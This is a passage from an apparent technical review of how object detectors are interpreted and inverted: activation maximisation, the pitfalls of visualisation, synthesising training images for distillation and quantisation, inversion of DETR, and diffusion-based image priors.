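These results apply fairly directly to Cao and Johnson's experiment with single anchors, which also used activation maximisation. To understand why an anchor detects a surfboard, it would also help to look at the photographs that give it the highest surfboard scores, as Girshick, Donahue and colleagues did for units in R-CNN. The results apply less directly to inverted false alarms, where the question is about the features of one particular window, because examples for a single unit cover only a small part of those features.

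### When the visualisation and the network disagree

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can have misleading visualisations and still work normally. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by activation maximisation, then combined the three:

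B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, such as 100. Suppose that D is 2 and F is 9 for a photograph of feathers. Since E is 1, B is max(0, −98) = 0 and C is 9, so A responds to feathers just as F does. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Activation maximisation on A will therefore produce a picture of a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

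The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. The network's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%, and they could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa.

Another version, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero for every ordinary photograph and become active only when the signal is unusually strong. Adding them to another network gave all 512 units in one layer almost the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

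This works because optimised images often activate units far more strongly than photographs do. For example, in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image optimised for the face area of a model that predicts brain responses activated that area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did.

#### Ordinary networks

Because people who build detectors rarely have a reason to sabotage their own visualisations, Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1. They made an image for each category and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

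The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, an image optimised for "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since two pictures of a cat can have different edges and colours. A difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because they are supposed to respond to parts such as paws and ears.

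Researchers could use the same check on a detector inversion. If an image matches the original photograph's features at one layer, it also matches at all later layers that depend only on that one, but its features at earlier layers may be very different from the photograph's.

Feature pyramids complicate inversion in many detectors because they pass features from several depths to the outputs along separate paths. Feather and colleagues inverted only stages where all the branches of a network had rejoined. Inverting RetinaNet would require matching the features on all five of its grids, because if only one were matched, differences in the others could still change the detections.

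#### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also studied how well one can predict a unit's value for a new image from its highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. They proved that, for neural networks in general, this information does not guarantee a better prediction than always guessing halfway between the two values.

The problem can occur even with a simple function. A detector might score two features a and b, each between 0 and 1, as either 2a + b or a + 2b. Both scores are lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0, and highest at (1, 1), where they equal 3, so the extremes don't show which one the detector uses. But at (1, 0) the first gives 2 and the second gives 1.

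If the feature vector must instead have a fixed length, the two scores can be told apart, because the highest-scoring vector points in the direction of the weights, (2, 1) or (1, 2). This is why pictures of HOG templates, whose scores are linear in the features, were relatively reliable for the positive weights. A deep detector's output has no such simple relation to the input pixels or early features.

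The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed. For almost any network, some other function has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between, though training may rarely produce such a function. The theorem matters less for feature inversion, which is meant to show only that two particular images have nearly the same features. It becomes relevant when somebody uses the reconstructed image to predict how the detector will respond to a third image.

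Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to come up with ideas but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too. Real examples can also mislead, because one can build a network whose most activating photographs are unrepresentative.

### Keeping the pictures closer to photographs

Some researchers responded by making the images more natural. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents a method called MACO. Like Torralba and Oliva's gist reconstructions, it searches only for the phases (positions) of the wave patterns that make up an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes (strengths) of these patterns at values found in natural images instead of taking them from one particular photograph (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*).

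Fel also found heat maps disappointing in tests with users. They were good enough to reveal a network's biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. Poor results for synthetic images are therefore no reason to assume heat maps would do better.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced activation maximisation with a program that adjusts an image until the activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real photographs of a category. Suppose a channel has activations of (5, 1, 3) at three places in the image, and the photographs typically have the values 2, 4 and 9. The program keeps the ranking of the three places and aims for (9, 2, 4). This discourages the repetition common in activation maximisation, because a channel can have only as many high values as it would in a photograph. To visualise a unit inside the network, the program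 uses photograph patches that activate the unit and gives more weight to features that contribute to its response.

#### How well VITAL did with people

In a study with 58 participants, people gave VITAL's pictures much higher ratings than those of competing methods. When asked to describe a picture in their own words, they also came closer to the correct category. A further study with 42 people repeated the covering task of Zimmermann and colleagues:

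| Method | Units for whole categories | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not tested |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 90% | 87% |

These scores are much higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found, even for the same older method. The networks were different, and Görgün and colleagues tested only four category units and nine inner units, so their questions may have been easier. They report no scores for people who saw photographs or no examples, so it is unclear whether VITAL beats the baseline that earlier synthetic images failed to beat. VITAL's lead over MACO is also small, amounting to three answers if each of the 42 people answered one category question per method.

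A more basic problem is that VITAL's pictures draw on real photographs of the category. The researchers tested this dependence by adding photographs from other categories to the 50 references and classifying the resulting pictures with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP recognised 66.6% of the pictures made with only the original references, but only 47.3% of those made with 20 unrelated photographs added. The accuracy of the network under study stayed at 99.9%.

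The reference photographs can therefore make a picture much easier or harder for another model to recognise without affecting the original network's answer. Weinzaepfel and colleagues' photo database similarly influenced their SIFT reconstructions. For a false alarm, the choice of references could decide what the picture shows. The water's features would tend to produce a car if matched to photographs of cars, and water if matched to photographs of the sea.

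### Showing people a deep detector's false alarms

None of these studies asked people to look at the inverted false alarms of a deep detector. A study that did so could use RetinaNet and the category "car", with four groups of windows from COCO photographs:

- real cars that the detector found
- false alarms on background, with the same range of scores and box sizes as the real cars
- background windows with low car scores
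- random feature vectors with no photograph behind them.

Matching the scores matters because any high-scoring window is likely to look somewhat like the object. The low-scoring windows and random vectors would show how often the image prior alone produces an image of a car.

The researchers would invert the features at several depths, several times each, with at least two priors. They would measure how closely each inverted image's features matched the target features and check that RetinaNet still predicted the same category and box. Since a detector can use context, they would also have to invert the features around the box.

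Viewers would choose from a list of categories, because asking "Is this a car?" makes people more likely to see one. Other viewers would judge the original photographs, which would also identify "false alarms" that are really cars the annotators missed. A third group would see the real photographs whose features are closest to the target, since real examples did so well in the study by Borowski and colleagues.

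The table shows three possible outcomes at one layer, with invented percentages of viewers who answer "car":

| Inverted window | Features look alike | Features differ | Prior adds cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm | 78% | 30% | 78% |
| Low-scoring background | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Random features | 5% | 5% | 70% |

In the first case, the features of the false alarms would visibly resemble those of cars, and inversions from earlier layers could show where the network lost the difference between the two. In the second case, the features would still contain useful information that the later layers failed to use. In the third, people could learn little about the detector from the pictures.

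A fourth possibility is that people recognise neither the real cars nor the false alarms, which would leave the question open. The results of Feather and colleagues make this quite likely for late layers. The researchers should also train a simple classifier to separate the features of real cars from those of false alarms, and test it on new photographs. If it succeeds, the features are not the cause of the false alarms, whatever people see in the images.

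A study could also test whether the pictures help people understand the detector by asking viewers to predict which of two partly covered copies of the photograph would still produce the false alarm. A group that saw only the covered copies would provide the baseline. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the baseline was already 60% correct.

By a standard calculation, the study would need about 300 windows in each group to reliably detect a difference between 80% and 70%, with one judgement per window. Vondrick and colleagues collected far more judgements than that in 2013, so a study of this size should be feasible.

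## Images made from detectors as training data, 2021–2026

Studies with viewers are slow, and their results depend on who the viewers are and what the researchers ask them. Another test, which needs no viewers, is to synthesise images from one detector, train a second detector on them, and run the second detector on real photographs. If the second detector finds cars in the photographs, the synthesised images contained information about cars, whether or not a person could have seen it.

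Engineers ran this test because a company may release a detector but keep its training photographs private, and two common procedures need images. Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and further training on images can recover some of the lost accuracy.

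### An image prior stored in the network

Many CNNs contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the channel's values over the current batch of images. It also stores running averages of both numbers for later use. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, turned these stored averages into an image prior for classifiers. Their method, DeepInversion, adds a penalty to the search:

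R_BN(x) = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̂²ₗ‖ )

Here μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the means and variances in layer l for the batch of images being constructed, and the hats mark the stored values. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 1 and variance of 4, and the current images produce a mean of 0.2 and variance of 0.5. The differences are 0.8 and 3.5, and gradient descent changes the pixels to reduce both.

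On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the teacher classified 95% of images correctly. A student trained on images made with only the older penalties on roughness and extreme pixels reached 30%, while one trained on DeepInversion's images reached 91%.

Because this prior comes from the network, it cannot add details from other photographs, as a dictionary or photo database can. But the stored numbers are averages over the whole training set, so using them to invert the features of a false alarm would pull the picture towards a typical training photograph.

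### DIODE

Chawla, Yin and colleagues (2021) extended the method to detectors in *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection*, calling it DIODE. Like layout inversion, DIODE optimises an image so that the detector outputs chosen categories and boxes. It minimises the detector's training loss plus R_BN and the older penalties.

For each image, the program chooses a random target by drawing one of COCO's 80 categories with equal probability, a centre anywhere in the picture, and a width and height between 10% and 75% of the picture's. It does not need COCO's annotations.

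At each step the program also alters the image at random before the detector processes it. It may flip or shift the image, change its brightness or contrast, or blank out part of it. Blanking helps most, presumably because it prevents all the evidence for an object from ending up in one small patch. The researchers tested the images by running a smaller detector, YOLOv3-Tiny, on them. Its mAP was 0.49 on images made without alterations, 0.70 on those made with blanking alone and 0.71 on those made with all five alterations.

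Unrequested objects appeared in these images too, such as a cup and a bowl near a microwave. Chawla and colleagues added those detected with high confidence to the targets. In another version, they tiled up to 25 single-object images into one picture.

They then made 120,000 images from a YOLOv3 detector (the teacher) and trained a new YOLOv3 (the student) from scratch to match the teacher's outputs on them. The table gives the student's mAP on real COCO photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The teacher scored 0.608.

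| Images used for distillation | Student's mAP |
|---|---|
| COCO, the teacher's own training photographs | 0.524 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.466 |
| DIODE, with boxes and categories from COCO | 0.462 |
| DIODE, keeping unrequested objects | 0.450 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 0.443 |
| DIODE, tiled | 0.435 |
| DIODE, one object per image | 0.418 |
| Driving photographs (BDD100k) | 0.313 |
| Street scenes from a video game (GTA5) | 0.285 |

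Students trained on the synthesised images did about as well as those trained on photographs of similar objects, and much better than those trained on pictures of roads. The road pictures are a weak comparison because they contain few of COCO's categories. They are more useful as a baseline for how much a student can learn from pictures that were not derived from the teacher. A student trained on them reached 0.313, 60% of the score with the original photographs, because the teacher's outputs accompany every picture and carry a great deal of information themselves.

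Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled a CIFAR-10 classifier using 50,000 abstract computer graphics, chosen so that the teacher's predictions covered the categories. The student scored 94.0% on real photographs, compared with 96.0% for a student trained on the original training set and 69.2% for one trained on pure noise. On the harder task of telling pets apart, the student trained on graphics scored 72.6%, compared with 86.8% for the one trained on the original images.

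A student model's good performance is poor evidence about its training images when it also learned from the teacher's outputs. The abstract graphics are not an inversion of the classifier. Chawla and colleagues did not test such graphics on YOLOv3, so it is unclear how much of DIODE's lead over the driving photographs would remain in a comparison with them.

### Training without the teacher's outputs

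A stricter version of the test gives the new detector only the images and the labels they were made to match. Nayak, Keswani and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Classification*, ran this version with Faster R-CNN. Their method starts from photographs of textures, which provide a varied background without objects, and places up to 20 random boxes in each. The detector's anchors supply the range of box sizes. A further loss term keeps the features of objects in the same category from becoming too alike. The method does not use batch-normalisation statistics.

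The labels are random, so the label "horse" and its box contain no information about what horses look like. If a detector trained this way recognises a horse in a photograph, it must have learned what horses look like from the synthesised pixels.

The researchers made images from a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC and used them to train several kinds of detector. The scores are mAP on real PASCAL photographs, out of 100:

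| New detector | Trained on PASCAL photographs | Trained on synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.1 | 50.9 |
| RetinaNet | 71.3 | 51.3 |
| FCOS | 64.0 | 46.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 69.2 | 41.1 |

This is the best evidence in this line of work that detector inversions contain real information about objects, because a detector that had learned only meaningless patterns would fail on photographs. It is stronger evidence than running other trained detectors on the images, as Cao and Johnson did, since those detectors may share weaknesses.

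The images are still much less effective than photographs as training data. On COCO, at the same IoU threshold, a detector trained on them scored 30.9, compared with 53.8 for one trained on photographs. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, training on the synthesised images gave 57.8, slightly less than the 58.5 from training on 5% of the real photographs. Letting the student learn from the teacher as well raised the COCO score from 30.9 to 41.3, so the teacher contributes a lot here too.

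Dataset distillation tries to replace a big training set with a very small one. *Fetch and Forge* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCOD, a distillation method that inverts a detector. *Mind the Gaps* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists results for training sets with 1% as many images as COCO, where DCOD's images gave an mAP of 12.1 and randomly chosen photographs 8.3. At 0.25%, the scores were 7.2 and 3.5. Inverted images can therefore train a detector better than randomly chosen photographs when the set is very small, though their relative advantage shrinks as the set grows.

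Collages of objects cut out of real photographs did far better, at 20.7. Some of that lead comes from training that also matched a teacher's features. Gan, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Room for Supervision*, argue that this practice can hide differences in image quality, so they trained with ordinary labels only. On the smallest set, 0.25% of COCO, the same collage method scored 7.8 in their test and 12.0 in the results of Xie and colleagues.

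### Repairing a quantised detector

Quantisation is a less demanding test because the compressed detector starts with the original's weights. It rounds each weight to the nearest available multiple of a step size. With 4 bits and a step of 0.1, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 1.3 becomes 0.7. Using 8 bits gives 256 values instead of 16, which makes the errors much smaller.

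Images made from detectors can be useful even if they show no objects. In *ZeroQ*, Cai, Yao and colleagues (2020) made images by matching only the batch-normalisation statistics of RetinaNet's backbone, then used them to find the range of values in each layer. RetinaNet kept its full mAP of 36.4 when quantised to 8 bits and scored 35.9 at 6 bits.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection*, added target objects and trained the compressed detector further. Their program revises the labels while it optimises the image:

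1. It starts from noise and one random box.
2. After a fixed number of steps, it runs the original detector on the unfinished image.
3. It adds confident detections that don't overlap the existing labels, and drops labels that the detector fails to find, keeping at least one.
4. It continues the search with the new labels and repeats.

The program does this at low resolution, then keeps the labels fixed and makes a larger image from new noise. The categories that accumulate appear about as often as they do in COCO, although the program chooses the first box at random. The detector evidently retains some information about which objects are common in its training set.

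The method's main results use 2,000 sets of real COCO annotations with synthesised pixels, not these labels. The table gives mAP on COCO, averaged over the usual IoU thresholds. LSQ+ is a standard way to train quantised networks.

| Training images | YOLOv5-l, 8 bits | YOLOv5-l, 6 bits | YOLO11-l, 8 bits | YOLO11-l, 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 photographs, LSQ+ | 46.3 | 43.4 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
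| 2,000 photographs, LSQ+ | 40.1 | 37.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| 2,000 synthesised images, real labels | 47.3 | 45.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

Li and colleagues also trained the compressed detector to match the original's outputs and internal features, which the standard method does not do. Without these two loss terms, the mAP of a small 4-bit YOLOv5 fell from 19.0 to 11.8, below the 17.2 reached with 2,000 photographs and standard training. The higher score therefore does not show that the synthesised images are better than photographs.

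The 8-bit results are also weak evidence because quantisation left little accuracy to recover. When Li and colleagues quantised the small YOLO11 without further training, using images only to set the ranges, it scored 46.0 with either their images or ZeroQ's, against 47.0 before compression. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit values between layers, the same method scored only about 11 with either set. Further training raised this to 41.2 with the images that had target objects and 37.9 with ZeroQ's, so the objects do help, but the benefit shows only when quantisation greatly lowers the detector's accuracy.

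Li and colleagues tested the version without real labels only on the smallest YOLOv5. It scored 32.0 at 6 bits, close to the 32.7 with real labels, and 15.0 at 4 bits, compared with 19.0 with real labels. Training on plain noise failed altogether.

They also made images from a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. Transformers of this type store no batch statistics, so the program instead used a prior based on how similar an image's patches are to one another. At 8 bits, the detector compressed using the generated images scored 45.1, compared with 44.4 using 2,000 photographs and 45.9 using the full training set.

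### Where optimised images fail

In *Zero-Shot Quantization for Object Detectors using Off-the-Shelf Generative Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran Li and colleagues' method on more models and at lower precision. They compared it with their own method, GoodQ, which does not invert the detector. Every method in the table used 2,000 images and no data augmentation.

| Training images | YOLOv5-s, 8 bits | YOLOv5-l, 8 bits | YOLOv5-l, 4 bits | YOLO11-l, 4 bits |
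|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, standard training | 32.6 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 36.3 |
| Li and colleagues, real labels | 35.4 | 45.7 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| Li and colleagues, no real labels | 35.9 | 30.4 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| GoodQ | 35.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 39.4 |

At 8 bits, removing the real labels lowered the large YOLOv5's score by 15 points but did not lower the small one's, so the lack of real labels cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, and Li and colleagues had chosen the number of images through experiments on the small model. Better settings might recover some of the loss.

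At 4 bits, the optimised images failed badly on YOLO11, even with real labels. On the large YOLOv5 they still beat photographs, but again with the help of distillation. Lee and colleagues also compared the image sets using Li and colleagues' training procedure throughout. In that comparison, accuracy fell much more at low precision with the optimised images than with real photographs.

GoodQ gets its pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The prompts name two categories and suggest several of each, for example many cars and a few people. A program estimates the mix of categories in the detector's training set from constants in the detector's last layer, then selects 2,000 of 160,000 pictures with a similar mix. The compressed detector then learns to match the original's outputs on the selected pictures.

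Lee and colleagues attribute GoodQ's success at low precision to the variety of its images. The average cosine distance between two images in the detector's features was 0.67 for GoodQ and 0.54 for the optimised images. Such variety is not enough by itself, though. At 4 bits, the small YOLOv5 reached an mAP of 16.0 with Stable Diffusion images made from simpler prompts and without selection, 18.4 with optimised images and real labels, and 21.0 with GoodQ's prompts and selection.

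The cars in GoodQ's pictures are recognisable, but they show what Stable Diffusion learned about cars. Stable Diffusion received only text, unlike diffusion models that researchers condition on a network's features. GoodQ improves on inversion for compressing detectors, but it reveals almost nothing about what is inside them beyond an estimate of which categories were common in training.

### Useful images and legible ones

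An image can be good training data even if people can't recognise what it shows. Yin and colleagues compared DeepInversion with an earlier method, DAFL, whose images they called "unrecognizable". A student network trained on DAFL's images scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 91.4% from DeepInversion's far more natural images. An extended version, Adaptive DeepInversion, reached 93.3%.

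Nayak and colleagues saw the same conflict in a detector. Smoothness penalties made their images look better but did not make them better training data. In one test, the penalty lowered the student's mAP from 27.2 to 20.9. With search steps ten times as large, it raised the score from 15.5 to 20.5, which was still below the 27.2 reached with smaller steps and no penalty.

The choice of prior therefore depends on what the images are for. Training scores cannot replace the studies with viewers, because a prior that helps viewers may lower the scores.

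### Useful images and a detector's mistakes

The scores also do not show whether the images preserve the causes of false alarms. Suppose a teacher finds 80 of 100 cars and mistakes 10 patches of water for cars. A student trained on the teacher's inverted images might find 60 of the cars and repeat all 10 mistakes or none of them. The studies above compare overall accuracy, which depends mostly on how well a detector finds real objects.

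To test whether inverted images pass on a detector's false alarms, one could train a student detector on the images, run it and the original detector, the teacher, on the same photographs, and count the false alarms they share. A second student, trained on real photographs, would provide the baseline, since separately trained detectors also make some of the same mistakes. Neither student should be given the teacher's outputs, which could pass on the mistakes independently of the images. If the first student shared many more false alarms with the teacher than the second did, the inverted images would contain something that causes them, but identifying it would take other experiments.

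Even that result would show only how the detector behaves in general, because these methods, like layout inversion, do not start from the features of a particular window.

The same idea could be applied to feature inversion. Researchers could invert the features of several thousand real cars and false alarms, train one classifier on the resulting images and another on the features themselves, and test how well each separates cars from false alarms in other windows. If only the classifier trained on features succeeded, the inversion probably lost a difference that was present in the features. If both succeeded but people saw a car in every image, the inversion would have preserved the difference in a form that people cannot see, and the car-like appearance would not be evidence that the features caused the false alarms.

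## Trained inverse networks and diffusion models, 2024–2026

In 2024, researchers returned to making images from the features of a particular photograph, which the methods that make training images from a detector do not use. They did this with inverse networks for transformer detectors and with image generators trained on huge photo collections. The resulting pictures are far more convincing than those of 2016, but this may be due more to the inverse network or the generator than to the detector's features.

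### DETR, a transformer detector

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced DETR (Detection Transformer), which uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. It works in four stages:

1. A CNN backbone turns the photograph into a coarse grid of features. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels gives 20 by 15 positions, or 300 "tokens", with 2,048 numbers each.
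2. The encoder reduces each token to 256 numbers. Then, in each of its layers, it updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all 300. It computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so distant parts of the picture can influence each other. This operation is known as self-attention.
3. The decoder starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, the object queries. For COCO there are 100 of them, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Layer by layer, the decoder mixes information between the queries and adds information from the encoder's tokens.
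4. A small network turns each query's final 256 numbers into a box and a category, or into the answer "no object".

To train DETR, a program pairs every true object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost, and trains the remaining queries to answer "no object". The cost of a pair is the box error minus the query's probability for the right category. Suppose a photograph contains one car and two queries report it. Query A has a probability of 0.90 for "car" and a box error of 0.20, so its cost is −0.70. Query B has 0.85 and 0.30, for a cost of −0.55. The program pairs the car with A and trains B to answer "no object", even though B was nearly as good, so DETR learns to report each object once.

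A DETR query can draw on the whole photograph, so its box lacks the separate set of features that a HOG window has. Inverting DETR therefore means inverting all the tokens, or all the queries, together.

### One inverse for each stage

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet, and each one went all the way back to the pixels. Rathjens and colleagues trained one inverse gⱼ for each stage of DETR, which only has to recover the output of the stage before it. Let x₀ be the photograph and x₁ to x₄ the outputs of the backbone, encoder, decoder and prediction stage. Training minimises the average of

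‖xⱼ₋₁ − gⱼ(xⱼ)‖²

over the COCO training photographs. To make a picture from a late stage, the program chains the inverses. For the decoder this gives

x̂ = g₁(g₂(g₃(x₃)))

Chaining saves a lot of computation. If a network has n equal stages and p weights in total, chained inverses need p weights, while end-to-end inverses need about p(n + 1)/2 because the inverse of each stage also has to cover all the earlier ones. For four stages, that would make the chained inverses 2.5 times smaller. The actual reduction was larger, from 358 million weights to 96 million, because the inverse of the backbone alone has 79 million weights and each of the four end-to-end networks needs its own copy. Training time fell from 114 to 51 minutes per pass through the data.

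To compare quality, the researchers joined the same parts into end-to-end inverses and trained them directly on the pixels. They also ran DETR on all the reconstructed photographs. Each photograph has 921,600 numbers at this size.

| Stage inverted | Numbers in its output | Pixel error (×100), chained | Pixel error (×100), end-to-end | DETR's AP, chained | DETR's AP, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
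| Backbone | 614,400 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Encoder | 76,800 | 4.60 | 4.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Decoder | 25,600 | 9.37 | 6.41 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Predictions | 9,600 | 10.12 | 6.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The end-to-end inverses have lower pixel error, largely because they produce grey wherever the features don't determine the image. The chained pictures have stronger colours and more recognisable objects, but from the decoder onwards their pixel error is even higher than that of a greyish average of all the photographs, in which nothing is recognisable. The HOG inversions showed the same conflict between low pixel error and natural appearance.

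Rathjens and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the two kinds of inverse fill gaps. An end-to-end inverse can leave a gap grey, whereas a chained inverse must first fill it with plausible features, which the next inverse then turns into a plausible object.

This makes interpretation harder. Suppose the encoder's features are (1, 0) for a horse facing left and (0, 1) for one facing right, and the decoder's output does not record the direction. The best output for the decoder's inverse is then (0.5, 0.5). There may be no photograph with those features, but the next inverse still produces an image, and the direction the horse faces in it is not evidence of the direction in the original.

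### Typical colours and vanishing objects

The researchers used COCO's object outlines to recolour single objects in photographs, making six versions of each: red, green, blue, two rotations of the colour wheel, and greyscale. Pictures reconstructed from DETR's backbone still showed the new colours. In pictures from the encoder the colours had faded or gone, and in those from the decoder almost none remained. A green stop sign came out red again, a blue bus came out red, a bear came out brown and a grey giraffe came out yellow.

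They did the same for the Vision Transformer (ViT), a classifier that splits the photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches and has no CNN backbone. The reconstructions from its features kept the false colours at every stage.

To quantify the effect, they measured how much the reconstructions of the six versions differed from one another. For DETR, the difference shrank up to the encoder, as expected. At the decoder it rose back to the level measured among the input photographs, probably because the shapes of the objects had begun to vary. This measure therefore cannot confirm the colour result at the decoder, where that result looks strongest.

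In a simpler test, the researchers recoloured whole photographs and ran the original networks on them, without any reconstruction. DETR's accuracy hardly changed, while ViT's fell. Because the test used no inverse network, this result cannot be an artefact of one. It shows that DETR's detections do not depend much on colour, but DETR's features may still contain the colour, just as AlexNet's last layer contained the colour of Dosovitskiy and Brox's green and blue apples.

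Shapes also changed. From the decoder onwards, a person became taller and lowered a hand, sunflowers became a generic green plant, a horse turned to face right, and a man with a tie was now also wearing a suit. Some bollards and a framed photograph, which DETR had not detected, disappeared. In a version where the last inverse received only the top category and the box for each query, a dark figure that looks like a second person appeared beside the horse. Cao and Johnson's layout inversions had produced similar unrequested additions.

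### DETR's false alarms

Rathjens and colleagues also looked at 200 of DETR's errors, which they drew at random from the COCO validation photographs. This is probably the closest anyone has come to repeating the HOG false-alarm analysis on a deep detector. They assigned each case by hand to one of three groups:

| Error | Expected pattern visible | Not visible | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missed objects: the object fades from stage to stage | 92 | 2 | 6 |
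| 100 false alarms: typical features of the reported category appear | 97 | 1 | 2 |

The last stage almost guarantees these striking figures, because an image reconstructed from the predictions will mostly repeat them. If DETR predicts a stop sign, the input to the last inverse includes a box and a high score for "stop sign", and any reasonable inverse will draw a stop sign there. If DETR misses a bicycle, the input has no high-scoring bicycle prediction to draw from.

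In the printed examples, the resemblance to the reported object builds up in the later stages. The backbone's features, which come earlier, may therefore still contain information that distinguishes the real object from the reported one.

However, the researchers did the sorting themselves and knew what DETR had reported. They report no comparison with correct detections, or with background where DETR reported nothing, so we can't tell how often the same inverses would show a stop sign that DETR had not reported.

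### What the detector loses and what the inverse adds

The AP column in the first table is the best evidence against reading these pictures literally. DETR computes every detection from the backbone's output, so if a reconstruction had the same features as the original, DETR would detect the same objects in it. But DETR scores about 0.42 on ordinary COCO photographs and only 0.05 on the backbone reconstructions. To a person, these look like blurred versions of the originals, with the layout and the objects in place, but the inverse has lost information that DETR needs. The score of 0.01 for the prediction stage is even odder, because there the inverse starts from the list of objects that DETR is supposed to find again.

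ViT did better on a similar test, correctly classifying 84% of the pictures reconstructed from its first stage and 60% of those from its encoder. Classification is the easier task, so the figures are not directly comparable, but ViT clearly treats its inversions much more like the originals.

Another experiment showed that the inverse fills gaps with plausible content. The researchers replaced 20% of DETR's backbone tokens with identical noise and reconstructed the picture. The result was a little blurrier and its colours shifted, but a viewer could not tell which tokens had been replaced. The researchers then built a backbone inverse that reconstructs each patch from its own token only. This made the noise visible but greatly reduced the quality of the reconstruction.

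The same experiment shows that the detector fills gaps too. When the noisy tokens first passed through DETR's encoder, even the patch-by-patch inverse showed hardly any trace of the noise, so the mixing must have happened in the encoder. In ViT, the noise stayed visible in its own patches whichever route the tokens took.

There is also fairly good evidence that the drift towards typical objects depends on the detector's design. Rathjens and colleagues retrained DETR as an ImageNet classifier, and its reconstructions still drifted, so detection as a task is not the cause. They then removed one or two of the last blocks from the CNN backbone. With each block removed, the reconstructions kept more of the original colours and shapes. The inverses learned from the same photographs each time, and yet the pictures changed, so the features must have changed. (The version with the shortest backbone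 also lost about 15% in accuracy, which may account for its poor pictures at the decoder.)

They tested the influence of the inverse by training its last part, from the backbone to the pixels, with two other measures of error. The bus still turned red and the man still wore a suit, which rules out the error measure in that part as the cause. They did not test the training photographs, which seem the more likely source of a red stop sign. If every stop sign in those photographs is red, the inverse can learn to colour stop signs red from their shape alone, without using any colour information in the features.

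The simplest reading is that DETR's later features make colour, pose and background details hard to recover, and the inverse replaces them with what is usual in COCO. The evidence does not show that DETR represents the bus as red. One could test this by training the inverse on recoloured photographs as well, or by training a simple classifier to read the object's colour from the encoder's output. If the classifier could tell a blue bus from a red one, that would show that the output still contains the colour.

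### Diffusion models as image priors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. Given pure noise, it removes a little at a time until a realistic picture appears. Different noise leads to a different picture, and a text prompt can steer the result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used such a model as the prior in the kind of search that Mahendran and Vedaldi had introduced. Their program does not adjust the pixels. It adjusts the starting noise v, and D(v) is the picture that the diffusion model makes from it:

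v* = argmin ‖f(D(v)) − φ‖² + λV(D(v))

V is the familiar roughness penalty. Before each step, the program rescales v to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the model makes realistic pictures only from noise of that kind. The search takes 1,500 steps, and each runs the whole diffusion model, with 20 rounds of noise removal.

The aim was to show a privacy risk. In some systems, a camera or phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. The photograph never leaves the device, but somebody who intercepts the features might rebuild it.

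One of the networks was YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, here with a ResNet-50 backbone. Zhang and colleagues inverted its features for 100 COCO photographs and compared their method with a search over pixels and with a search that used only the diffusion model's decoder, the part that turns a compressed picture into pixels. The figures are inception scores:

| What the search adjusts | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
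|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5.60 | 3.75 | 1.29 |
| Input to the decoder | 6.96 | 5.80 | 4.47 |
| Starting noise of the diffusion model | 8.13 | 7.22 | 6.32 |

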